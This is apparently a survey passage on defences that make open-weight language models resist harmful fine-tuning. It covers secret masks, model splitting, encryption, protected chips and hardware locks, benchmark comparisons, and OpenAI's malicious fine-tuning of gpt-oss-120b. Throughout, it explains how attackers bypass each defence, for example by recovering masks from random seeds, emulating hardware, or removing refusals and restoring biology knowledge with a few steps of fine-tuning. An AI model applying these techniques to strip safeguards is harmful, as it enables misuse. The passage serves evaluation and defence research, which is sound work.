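In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker who can read and rearrange all of a model's weights can undo a broad class of defences that slow training, for instance by adding layers to the model. They suggest that future work borrow methods from conventional security, such as encryption and protected hardware. Such defences withhold a key, some of the weights or the only type of chip that will run the model, and most withhold it from honest users as well as attackers.

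### A secret list of trained weights

Private mask pretraining (PMP), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, stays closest to an ordinary open release. The developer publishes every weight and hides only the list of which ones it trained:

1. The developer starts with random weights and, for each batch of text, picks out the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, meaning those whose adjustment would change the error most.
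2. When the selection has barely changed for five steps in a row, the developer fixes it. This list of weights is the mask.
3. The developer pretrains only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep their random starting values, although the model still uses them in every calculation.
4. The developer publishes all the weights and gives the mask only to trusted users.

A trusted user fine-tunes only the weights in the mask. Other people don't know which weights are in the mask, so their fine-tuning also changes the weights that the developer left frozen at random values. The trained weights have adapted to those values, so changing the values should disturb what the model has learned.

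Wang and colleagues support this with a short calculation. Let L be the model's error on its pretraining data. Pretraining brings the gradient of L to zero for the weights in the mask, but not necessarily for the frozen ones. If an outsider then takes a fine-tuning step of size η against the gradient g of a new task, L changes by about

−η × (∇L · g) + (η²/2) × gᵀHg,

where ∇L is the gradient of L and H describes its curvature. Wang and colleagues assume that the error surface curves upwards along the frozen weights, which makes the second term positive, and conclude that the step raises L on average. But they also note that the first term has no guaranteed sign. When η is small, the first term outweighs the second, so the step could just as well lower L. The calculation also concerns error on the pretraining data, not on the new task.

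The experiments used GPT-2 and a model with 1.1 billion parameters, each pretrained with and without PMP. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on GLUE, a collection of short language-comprehension tests. The table gives the larger model's percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning all its weights without the mask.

| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | PMP, before | PMP, after |
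|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive or negative? (SST-2) | 50.7 | 83.1 | 50.8 | 76.0 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 36.8 | 86.5 | 38.7 | 78.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 36.8 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 50.6 | 79.4 | 50.7 | 63.8 |
| Average of all nine scores | 38.4 | 68.6 | 42.2 | 59.6 |

PMP cut the average fine-tuning gain from 30 points to 17, so an outsider can still teach the model a good deal. Neither a different learning rate nor more passes over the data closed the gap. A random mask of the same size gave weaker protection. Fine-tuning with the secret mask did at least as well as fine-tuning without it, but recovered only part of the gain lost to PMP.

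These results come from models pretrained on only 164 million tokens (20,000 steps of 32 sequences, each 256 tokens long). At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the larger model would have been trained on 22 billion. Its pretraining took about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly as many as the $2 attack on Olmo 3 32B. Before fine-tuning, both versions scored close to chance on most of the tests, so the experiment can't show whether PMP would preserve the abilities of a capable model. A fine-tuning run 1% as long as this pretraining would last only 200 steps, which would be weak evidence of how a fully trained model would withstand fine-tuning on 55 billion tokens.

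### Whether an attacker could find the mask

Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't work out which weights are in the mask by looking at gradients, because the gradients of trained and frozen weights overlap. But the attacker they consider sees only a few gradients and doesn't know what share of the weights the mask contains or how masking affects the gradients. A real attacker could read the paper, pretrain a small model with a known mask, and learn what to look for. Computing one gradient takes about as much compute as one training step, so even the hobbyist could average thousands of them.

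Wang and colleagues left near-zero gradients out of their plot to make it easier to read, and mention that most of these belonged to frozen weights. Small gradients might therefore help an attacker guess which weights are frozen. The attacker may not need the exact mask, because leaving most of the frozen weights alone might be enough to make fine-tuning work.

An attacker could also find the frozen weights without using gradients. These weights still have the values that a random-number generator gave them before pretraining, and the experiments started that generator from the number 42. Anyone who knows the starting number and the setup code can regenerate the initial weights and see which ones never changed. A developer could prevent this by using a long, secret starting number. Wang and colleagues tested neither this attack nor the cruder one of training all the weights on ordinary text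 until the frozen ones fit in with the rest.

### Splitting the model between parties

A developer can instead hold back some of the weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a model split between two parties, Alice, who holds the first layer, and Bob, who holds the rest. To run the model, Alice computes her layer's output and sends it to Bob, who completes the calculation. To train it, Bob also sends back an error signal so that Alice can update her layer. Neither can run or fine-tune the model alone without reconstructing the part the other holds.

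To measure how hard that is, Martic and colleagues replaced part of a trained model with fresh random weights and retrained it, giving the attacker all the original training data. They define the difficulty as

(training steps needed to return to a given performance) ÷ (training steps the original model needed to reach it).

A value of 1 means the surviving weights do not help, and a value near 0 means the missing part can be replaced with almost no training. The experiments covered two image-recognition networks and three systems that play video games. In many settings, full recovery took about 40% of the original training. Partial recovery was often much faster.

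The number of missing weights hardly affected how difficult the repair was. Varying the width of one image network changed its size about tenfold but did not significantly change the difficulty. Game-playing systems were harder to repair, probably because a damaged system plays too badly to generate useful experience. The repair became much easier when the attacker could use a store of moves from the intact system.

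On Olmo 3 32B, 40% of pretraining would cost about $840,000. That is four times the most the state-level group would spend on this model, though the community could afford it. But there are reasons to expect a lower price for a language model. Martic and colleagues describe their figures as upper limits and think much faster methods probably exist. For one of the image networks, they cut the learning rate to its lowest value after 45,000 batches in the original training and after 20,000, or 44% as many, in the repair. Performance often improves sharply after such a cut, so scheduling it that late in the repair may have inflated the 40%.

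That network, ResNet50, has skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. It regained partial performance using far fewer resources than the network without them. Modern language models also have skip connections, and an attacker may be satisfied with partial performance.

Later research hasn't established how much it would cost to reconstruct the hidden part of a language model. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model. They say that researchers don't yet understand how the cost depends on the model's size or the share that is hidden, and that early work on language models hasn't measured the effect of where the model is split. A developer who hides a larger share must do more of the computing. The parties also have to exchange data for every token. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model can write at most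 20 tokens a second, however fast the computers are.

Secure multiparty computation offers much stronger protection than splitting by layers. It divides every number into shares that reveal nothing individually, and the parties calculate with the shares. The protection is mathematically guaranteed as long as the parties don't collude. In 2018, Martic and colleagues estimated that this takes more than 24 times as much computation, plus at least 16 bytes of communication for each multiplication. At that rate, parties running a 32-billion-parameter model would have to send about 500 gigabytes to produce one token. Newer protocols may need far less, but this overhead is why the researchers looked for a less demanding method.

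### Running an encrypted model

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. If Enc encrypts a number and Dec decrypts it, then

Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b,

where ⊗ is an operation on encrypted numbers that corresponds to multiplication. A developer could publish encrypted weights, and users could run the model without ever seeing them. In the version that Casper and colleagues sketch, only the developer can encrypt the users' prompts. Somebody also has to decrypt the answers, and in an ordinary scheme the key that does this would decrypt the weights too. The developer therefore has to take part in every request and can refuse any of them.

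Encryption still allows fine-tuning, and Martic and colleagues point out that even an outsider can train a model in encrypted form. But the attacker can't use the result without someone who holds the key, so encryption would stop all three attackers for as long as the key stays secret.

It currently requires too much computation and memory to use on large models. Martic and colleagues reported that it increased both more than 1,000-fold. Olmo 3 32B takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousandfold increase would fill 800 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. More recently, Casper and colleagues say that existing frameworks can still handle only models with tens of millions of parameters in practice, which is about a thousandth the size of Olmo 3 32B.

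A state-level attacker would have little reason to break the defence mathematically, because it could bribe an employee, break into the developer's network or order a developer in its own country to hand over the key. A key is also much smaller than a file of weights, so a thief can copy it faster and with less risk that someone notices the traffic.

Functional encryption would in principle remove the need for a single key that decrypts everything. Each key reveals only the result of one chosen calculation on the encrypted data. A developer could encrypt the weights and issue a key that reveals only the model's answer to a particular prompt. But if every prompt needs its own key, the developer is again running a service. To let people use the model on their own, the developer would have to issue a key that works for any prompt but reveals only the model's answers, so that nobody could usefully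 take the model apart.

Rosati and colleagues name functional encryption as a possible way to get real security guarantees, but they don't build such a system or estimate how much computation it would need for a language model. Even if it worked perfectly, attackers could still distill the model.

### Protected areas inside a chip

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. The developer distributes encrypted weights and releases the key only after receiving proof from the chip that it is running an approved program, a procedure known as attestation. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The approved program can answer prompts but block training, and it can include filters that the owner can't switch off.

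Unlike homomorphic encryption, a trusted execution environment lets the chip calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the method doesn't inherently limit the size of the model. It does need a chip that supports it. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) compared ten AI chips and listed only two that do, Nvidia's H100 and H200. They say that such security measures often bring significant overhead in speed, complexity or special equipment, but they don't measure the slowdown for trusted execution environments.

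The protection depends on people with physical access to the chip being unable to extract its secrets. A hobbyist is unlikely to manage it. A state can buy chips, open them, measure their power consumption or radiation while they run, and look for design flaws. It might also obtain the manufacturer's signing keys and forge the proof that an approved program is running. After a single successful attack, the attacker can fine-tune the decrypted weights on any hardware.

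Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list tamper-proof hardware among the unsolved problems and caution that many of the tools they survey are still hypothetical. They also warn that hardware features that would let outsiders monitor large AI projects could also be used to spy on individuals.

### Locking a model to a type of chip

Clifford and colleagues tried cheaper locks that don't need a protected area. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware. Some chips, for example, calculate efficiently with sparse models, in which many weights are zero. Clifford and colleagues fine-tuned models to work at one level of sparsity, p₁, and fail at another, p₂, by minimizing

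L(p₁) + λ × (ε − L(p₂))².

L is the model's error, ε is a high target error for the wrong setting, and λ sets the weight given to reaching that target. The lock worked well on small image networks. A network that scored 93% at the right sparsity did no better than chance at the wrong sparsity. The same approach locked models to particular number formats, although it failed when the permitted and forbidden formats both used eight bits.

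An attacker can get around a soft lock by imitating the right hardware in software. On the language model OPT-2.7B, imitation nearly halved the processing speed, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second for the sparsity lock and from 3,505 to 1,865 for the number-format lock. If training slowed down as much, the attack on Olmo 3 32B would cost about $4 instead of $2. Retraining can also remove the lock. Image networks locked at 50% sparsity regained most of their accuracy in about five passes over the data, though those locked at lower levels did not fully recover. Adding random noise to the weights also helped in some cases.

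A hard lock encrypts or scrambles the weights with a key derived from the hardware. In one version, the key is the number of clock cycles a chip takes to do a long series of additions. For some chip models, this number is the same on every chip. A small image network kept its accuracy of 95.4% with the right key but scored 10%, no better than guessing, with a wrong one. Unlocking took at most 2.7 seconds and happened only when the model loaded.

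This key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Clifford and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds per guess for their strongest scrambling method, so trying every key for the small network would take about 380 hours of processor time. Each guess would take longer for a large language model, but an attacker can avoid guessing by renting a common chip and counting the cycles. Clifford and colleagues also published the counts for several common chips, including Nvidia's A100.

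A better source for the key is the pattern in a memory chip when it powers up. Tiny manufacturing differences make this pattern unique to each chip and far too complex to guess. Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible to break such a lock without the authorised device. But their design unlocks the weights in the device's memory, where an owner with full control of the machine may be able to copy them. Their threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware, and they say none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

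Another fingerprint, based on rounding errors, changes with the version of the machine-learning software, so a routine update could lock out honest users. Ageing chips and minor changes in chip design could have the same effect.

### What users would lose

Casper and colleagues do not count split models, encrypted models and hardware locks as open-weight releases in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. The table shows what an ordinary user could still do with each defence, assuming it works as intended.

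| Defence | Run the model alone | Fine-tune it | Study the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mask pretraining | Yes | Yes, with poorer results | Yes |
| Model splitting | No | Only with the developer's help | Only some of them |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | Only with the developer's help | No |
| Trusted execution environment | On approved chips, once the developer sends a key | Only if the approved program allows it | No |
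| Soft hardware lock | Yes, but slowly on other chips | Yes | Yes |
| Hard hardware lock | On authorised devices | On authorised devices | On authorised devices |

The defences that leave users the most freedom also offer the weakest protection. Private mask pretraining and soft locks preserve most of what users value in open weights, but nothing in the tests suggests that either would make an attack expensive. Homomorphic encryption and trusted execution environments could stop far richer attackers, but only by preventing much of the independent work that open weights make possible. For example, Casper and colleagues mention the safety research that outsiders did on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, after its release. Those outsiders could not have examined the model's weights if they had only been able to send prompts to a sealed chip.

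This loss matters less if the alternative is a hosted model, whose users can't see the weights either. Clifford and colleagues point out that a hardware lock could let people use a model offline that would otherwise be hosted, for example in a hospital scanner or a car. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as possible intermediate stages, in which a developer watches how people use a model before publishing it in full and so ending the protection.

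Protected hardware works best for a developer who doesn't plan to release the weights and fears only theft. If the weights are decrypted only inside protected chips in the developer's own data centre, a thief who copies the stored files gets nothing usable, and customers notice no difference. The state-level group would then have to steal the key, compromise the chips or recruit someone with access to both. The cost of the attack would depend on the developer's physical security and staff, and hardly at all on how many training steps the fine-tuning needs.

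## Comparative tests of many defences

Developers who test their own defences choose different models, attacks and measures of success. TAR's developers mainly counted correct answers about biology, while RepNoise's mainly scored how harmful the model's answers were, so readers couldn't tell from their papers which defence an attacker would need more resources to defeat. A comparative test applies the same attacks and measure to every model, and people with no stake in a particular defence usually choose the attacks.

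Several groups have tested many defences side by side since 2025. Cheap fine-tuning defeated almost every defence that left the model useful, but no group gave the attacker a budget close to 1% of the model's pretraining budget.

### Eight ways of removing biology from one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started every defence from the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight unlearning methods to remove the same biology texts and saved the model at eight points during each method's training. Adding a version of TAR released by its developers gave them 65 models. They ran 11 attacks on each model, five that only search for an effective prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal activity.

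Before the attacks, they graded how well each method had removed biology without damaging everything else:

score = [(B₀ − B) − (U₀ − U)] ÷ (B₀ − 0.25).

B₀ and B are the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, and 0.25 is the accuracy expected from random guessing. U₀ and U are the corresponding weighted averages of its scores on three tests of general ability. A model scores 1 if it is reduced to guessing on WMDP-Bio and keeps all its general ability. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 42 points but also lowered general ability by 38, so its score was (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45, or about 0.09.

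The table gives results for five of the eight methods. ELM trains a model to write as if it knew nothing about the subject.

| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after the best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
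| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

The attacks almost completely undid the two methods with the best scores. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks lasted no more than 16 steps, but their list of settings includes four attacks of 25 or 50 steps. The shortest attack was a single step on 64 extracts, totalling at most about 33,000 tokens, from biology papers chosen to be harmless. It raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step can hardly have taught the models that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

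TAR resisted much better, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation before the attacks, so Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable. They also trained most of their TAR models for only 200 steps, with simulated attacks of 16 steps, while TAR's developers trained for 750 steps with simulated attacks of 64 steps.

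### Searching for the attacker's best settings

Each of those fine-tuning attacks used one fixed set of settings, whereas *TamperBench* searches for better ones. For each combination of model and attack, a program tries 40 sets of learning rate, number of steps and other options. It keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. The search covers eight of the nine attacks. The ninth, which alters the model's internal activity instead of its weights, took too much computation to repeat so often. Across 21 models, the search comes to 6,720 fine-tuning runs.

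*TamperBench* measures harm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests and an automatic judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on each. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the undefended version scored 0.88. TAR lowered that score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

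The limit on lost ability prevents the search from selecting useless models. Without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. Such a model complies with every request but may be too weak to give useful answers.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They then tuned two of the defences to resist a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Booster, one of the two, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under that attack. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still had a harm score of 0.82 or above. A defence like this might help a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who is trying to remove it.

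Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In smaller trials on undefended models, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, so size alone did not protect them. *TamperBench* tests only whether models keep refusing, and it includes no model with filtered pretraining data.

### Scoring the whole course of an attack

A test that looks at a model only before and after an attack can't distinguish a defence that fails at once from one that fails near the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At step t they calculate

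TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two means that a model can't earn a high score by becoming useless. The tamper resistance integral adds up this score over the whole attack:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack, with the integral divided by its length T.

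Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout an attack. Both start with a safety of 0.75, which drops to 0.3 after 400 steps in the first model and after 50 steps in the second. Both end with a TRS of 0.18, but over the whole attack the first averages about 0.40 and the second about 0.21.

Dahlgren and Muhamed compared 11 models under four attacks. Phi-3-Mini, a small undefended model from Microsoft, came first with a score of 0.358. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, scored 0.321. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and Llama 3 with circuit breaking scored 0.297. TAR came last with 0.145.

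The gap of 0.005 between latent adversarial training and no defence is too small to be meaningful. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each measurement used only 100 questions per test. The defended and undefended models also come from different releases of Llama.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its low rank reflects these failures and is weak evidence of how much biology the attack recovered.

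A model that never knew much biology can also score well on this measure without resisting fine-tuning, because it starts with high safety and may keep it. This could be part of the reason an undefended model came first. The average also doesn't matter to a well-funded attacker, who can save copies of the model throughout the attack, keep the most useful one, and continue past step 500 if none is good enough.

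### How many steps ten defences lasted

Rosati and colleagues came closer to measuring the effort an attack takes. They fine-tuned models protected with ten earlier defences at five learning rates and counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%, averaging over three runs. They stopped a run after 510 steps if the model had not passed that threshold. The table gives results for three of the five learning rates. NPO trains a model to make unwanted text less likely, and gradient difference raises the error on hazardous text while lowering it on ordinary text.

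| Model | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 223 (varied widely) | 70 | 50 |
| NPO-SAM, another variant of NPO | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 126 | 66 | 66 |
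| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | not tested | more than 510 | 126 |

At the highest rate, the strongly filtered model lasted longest, at about 126 steps. TAR lasted about 66 and the undefended model about 10. Across the three rates, the attack took three to seven times as long on TAR as on the undefended model. That increase would be useful against an attack that already cost $100,000, but attacking the undefended model here costs only a few cents.

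The filtered model's lead is harder to interpret because the model isn't a Llama model. It is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and was weaker from the start, so an attacker might need more steps even without the filter. The fair comparison would be with an unfiltered version of the same model, which isn't in the table.

Rosati and colleagues had a reason to want the older defences to fail, because they were also presenting a rival, SpecDef, which changes the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning ruins the model. But RepNoise, one of the older defences, came from Rosati's own group and did no better than most of the others. Their comparison also favours SpecDef because they count an attack that ruins the model as a failed attack. By that standard SpecDef did well against the training methods they tried, but they also prove in the same paper that a skilled attacker can undo it.

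### Why the step counts disagree

TAR's developers first claimed that it resisted 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but later claimed only hundreds. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to up to 10,000. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences withstand several hundred steps when outsiders test them, while Rosati and colleagues found 66 and 126 steps. Much of the difference arises because the groups counted different things.

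The number of steps a defence withstands depends in good part on the learning rate. In the same test, with the same threshold, TAR failed after 66 steps at the highest rate but withstood all 510 at 10⁻⁶, where its score ended at 31%. Six other defences also withstood all 510 steps at that rate. The filtered model lasted the full 510 steps at 10⁻⁵ but only 126 at 3 × 10⁻⁵. "Several hundred steps" is therefore a fair description at some learning rates, but it overstates resistance at the rate an attacker would choose.

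An attack with fewer steps can train on more text if its batches are larger. For example, 66 steps with 128 samples each use about twice as much text as 500 steps with 8 samples each.

The groups also define success differently. Che and colleagues look for a rise of 10 points, Rosati and colleagues look for an accuracy above 60%, and TAR's developers reported an average over all their attacks. Scores can differ even on the same test. On WMDP-Bio, Rosati and colleagues measured 48% for the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, while Che and colleagues measured 70% for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The models differ, but a gap that wide suggests the two groups also asked or marked the questions differently.

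TAR resisted eight of Che and colleagues' nine fine-tuning attacks but failed after 66 steps in the later test. Both results can be right, because none of the nine attacks ran for more than 50 steps.

TAR's developers found that it consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps, at three learning rates. This is hard to reconcile with its failure after 66 steps in Rosati and colleagues' comparison. The base model may be one reason. Rosati and colleagues report using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas TAR's developers defended the earlier Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a defence may be weaker when someone else rebuilds it on another model. But Qi and colleagues broke TAR on the developers' own released model with modest changes to the attack, so the base model is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

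The results for the filtered model differ more. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. Processing that many in 126 steps would take 2.4 million tokens per step, about 80 times as many as in the original attack. The learning rate, the training text and the success threshold are therefore more likely explanations than batch size. The filtered model started at 41% in the later test, less than it would have scored by always choosing the longest answer, so fine-tuning may partly have taught it how to take the test. To settle this, researchers would need to run both attacks on the same model and score the results on the same questions.

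In money, the dispute is small, since even the hobbyist could afford either attack.

### Steps may be the wrong unit

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a defended model to misuse it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning were brittle even without fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that people could misuse defended models without further training, because the harmful knowledge was still in them.

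For such a model, the number of steps to relearn is only an upper limit on the fine-tuning an attacker needs, and the attacker may need none. Ranking defences by steps could even put the wrong one first, if the defence that resists fine-tuning longest is the easiest to defeat by another method. A comparison should therefore record the successful misuse that took the fewest resources, whatever the method.

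### What a small test can show

If testers break a defended model for $2, the cheapest attack that works on it costs at most $2. Richer attackers can do the same, so the defence fails against them too, whatever other evidence supports it. This is why even tiny tests have been so informative about existing defences.

If the testers spend $2 and fail, they have shown only that the attacks they tried don't work at that price, not that every working attack costs more than $2. Another $2 attack with a different learning rate might succeed, and the same attack might succeed for $3. TAR, for example, did well against attacks of up to 50 steps but failed at about 66.

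Failed attacks are better evidence that a model is resistant when the attacks are varied, but only up to a point. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks did, so a model's results on some attacks are a good guide to its results on others. Attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology texts fitted these patterns worst. They also differed considerably from one another, so a model's resistance to a few of them is weak evidence that it would resist the rest.

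More data can also strengthen an attack. When *TamperBench* raised the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, the harm score of the best attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from about 0.63 to 0.7. An attacker with a million dollars could use far more than 3,000 examples.

### What a test at 1% of pretraining would need

The table compares the largest attacks in three of the comparative tests with the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B. The token counts are based on the maximum example length each test allowed, so the real figures are probably lower.

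| Test | Largest fine-tuning attack | Tokens, at most | Share of Olmo 3 32B's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 400 examples, read twice | 0.4 million | 0.000007% |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 steps of 8 examples | 8 million | 0.00015% |
| *TamperBench* | 1,024 steps of 16 examples | 34 million | 0.0006% |
| 1% run | | 55 billion | 1% |

The relearning runs by Rosati and colleagues ended by step 510. To reach 55 billion tokens by then, they would have had to use over 100 million tokens per step, 13 times as many as Olmo 3's developers used in pretraining.

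Two experiments on missing knowledge used more than 1% of the model's pretraining budget, but Shilov and colleagues attacked a tiny model, and Marosi and Antal trained theirs further on ordinary mixed text, which is an inefficient way to teach one subject. Neither experiment shows what a determined attacker using 1% of the pretraining budget could do to a capable defended model.

Computing costs need not prevent such a test. A 1% run on the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $900, so a search over 40 settings would cost about $36,000, which many research groups could raise. On Olmo 3 32B, the same search would cost about $840,000 for one type of attack and $6.7 million for eight types, the number *TamperBench* uses. The larger sum is more than three times the cost of pretraining the model. Testers would have to search with small runs and save the money for a few large ones. They might then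 choose attack settings that work well for a thousand steps but badly in a long run, which would make the defence look stronger than it is.

Testers would also need an undefended model of the same size and training, and would have to fine-tune it in the same way. Training on 55 billion tokens of biology would teach almost any model a lot of biology, so they can measure the defence's effect only by comparing the two models. Scores at regular intervals, as in the work of Dahlgren and Muhamed, would show how much the attacker has to spend to reach each level of ability. An attacker with this budget could also hire experts, so the testers should have the defence's code and enough time to invent an attack for it.

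Suitable text would be the scarcest resource, since even a 1% run on the small *Deep Ignorance* model would have to repeat its collection of hazardous text dozens of times. Far more text is available for a harmless stand-in such as medicine, which Rathi and Radford used. A stand-in would also be safer, because a successful attack on the real subject would leave the testers with a dangerous model.

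## Evidence from released open-weight models

None of the comparative tests gave the attacker a large budget. OpenAI came closer to doing so in 2025, when it fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original weights. People have also been altering released models for years, which provides another kind of evidence. Both kinds are more informative about undefended models than about defences, since developers of the most popular open models haven't reported using any tamper-resistant training.

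### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their procedure malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagine an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. At the price per operation used for Olmo 3 32B, that would cost almost $10 million. The state-level group would therefore have $100,000 to $1 million to spend on this model, and the imagined attacker has at least that much.

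The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With little tuning of the training settings, refusals fell to almost zero and the model kept its general abilities.

They then trained for each domain separately. For biology, the model practised answering public and in-house questions with a web browser. It also practised finding mistakes that o3, a closed OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory procedures. The researchers added this exercise because in early trials the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes. For hacking, it practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers blocked websites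 that contained the solutions.

### Results in biology and hacking

The table compares o3 and three competing open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) with the model fine-tuned for biology. The version of o3 used in these biology tests did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that papers rarely spell out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
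| Finding errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining failed experiments, using unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

Part of the improvement came from removing refusals. The released model declined to answer the questions about biological threats and so scored zero, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert score of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, even after training on that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

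Fine-tuning for hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every model failed every time without hints. The original gpt-oss-120b had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as bad time management and giving up too early, and the browser provided useful information only 4% of the time.

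Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of a program for flaws might be able to fail that many times, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

### Why OpenAI released the model

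OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested, before deciding on release, whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability, a level in its internal safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking.

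OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss-120b would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, some open model already scored at or near its level. This comparison matters to the release decision because attackers can choose whichever open model is easiest to misuse.

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models they compared with gpt-oss-120b or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. This makes their conclusion about the added risk more cautious, since gpt-oss-120b would have less of an advantage over stronger models. But the risk from open models as a whole may have been higher than the tests indicated.

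They warn that a series of releases could reach dangerous levels even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. The comparison with o3 shows how quickly such a reference point can become outdated. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, was released in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. It scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 147.3 for o3. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology specifically, but o3's level of general ability is no longer out of reach for open models.

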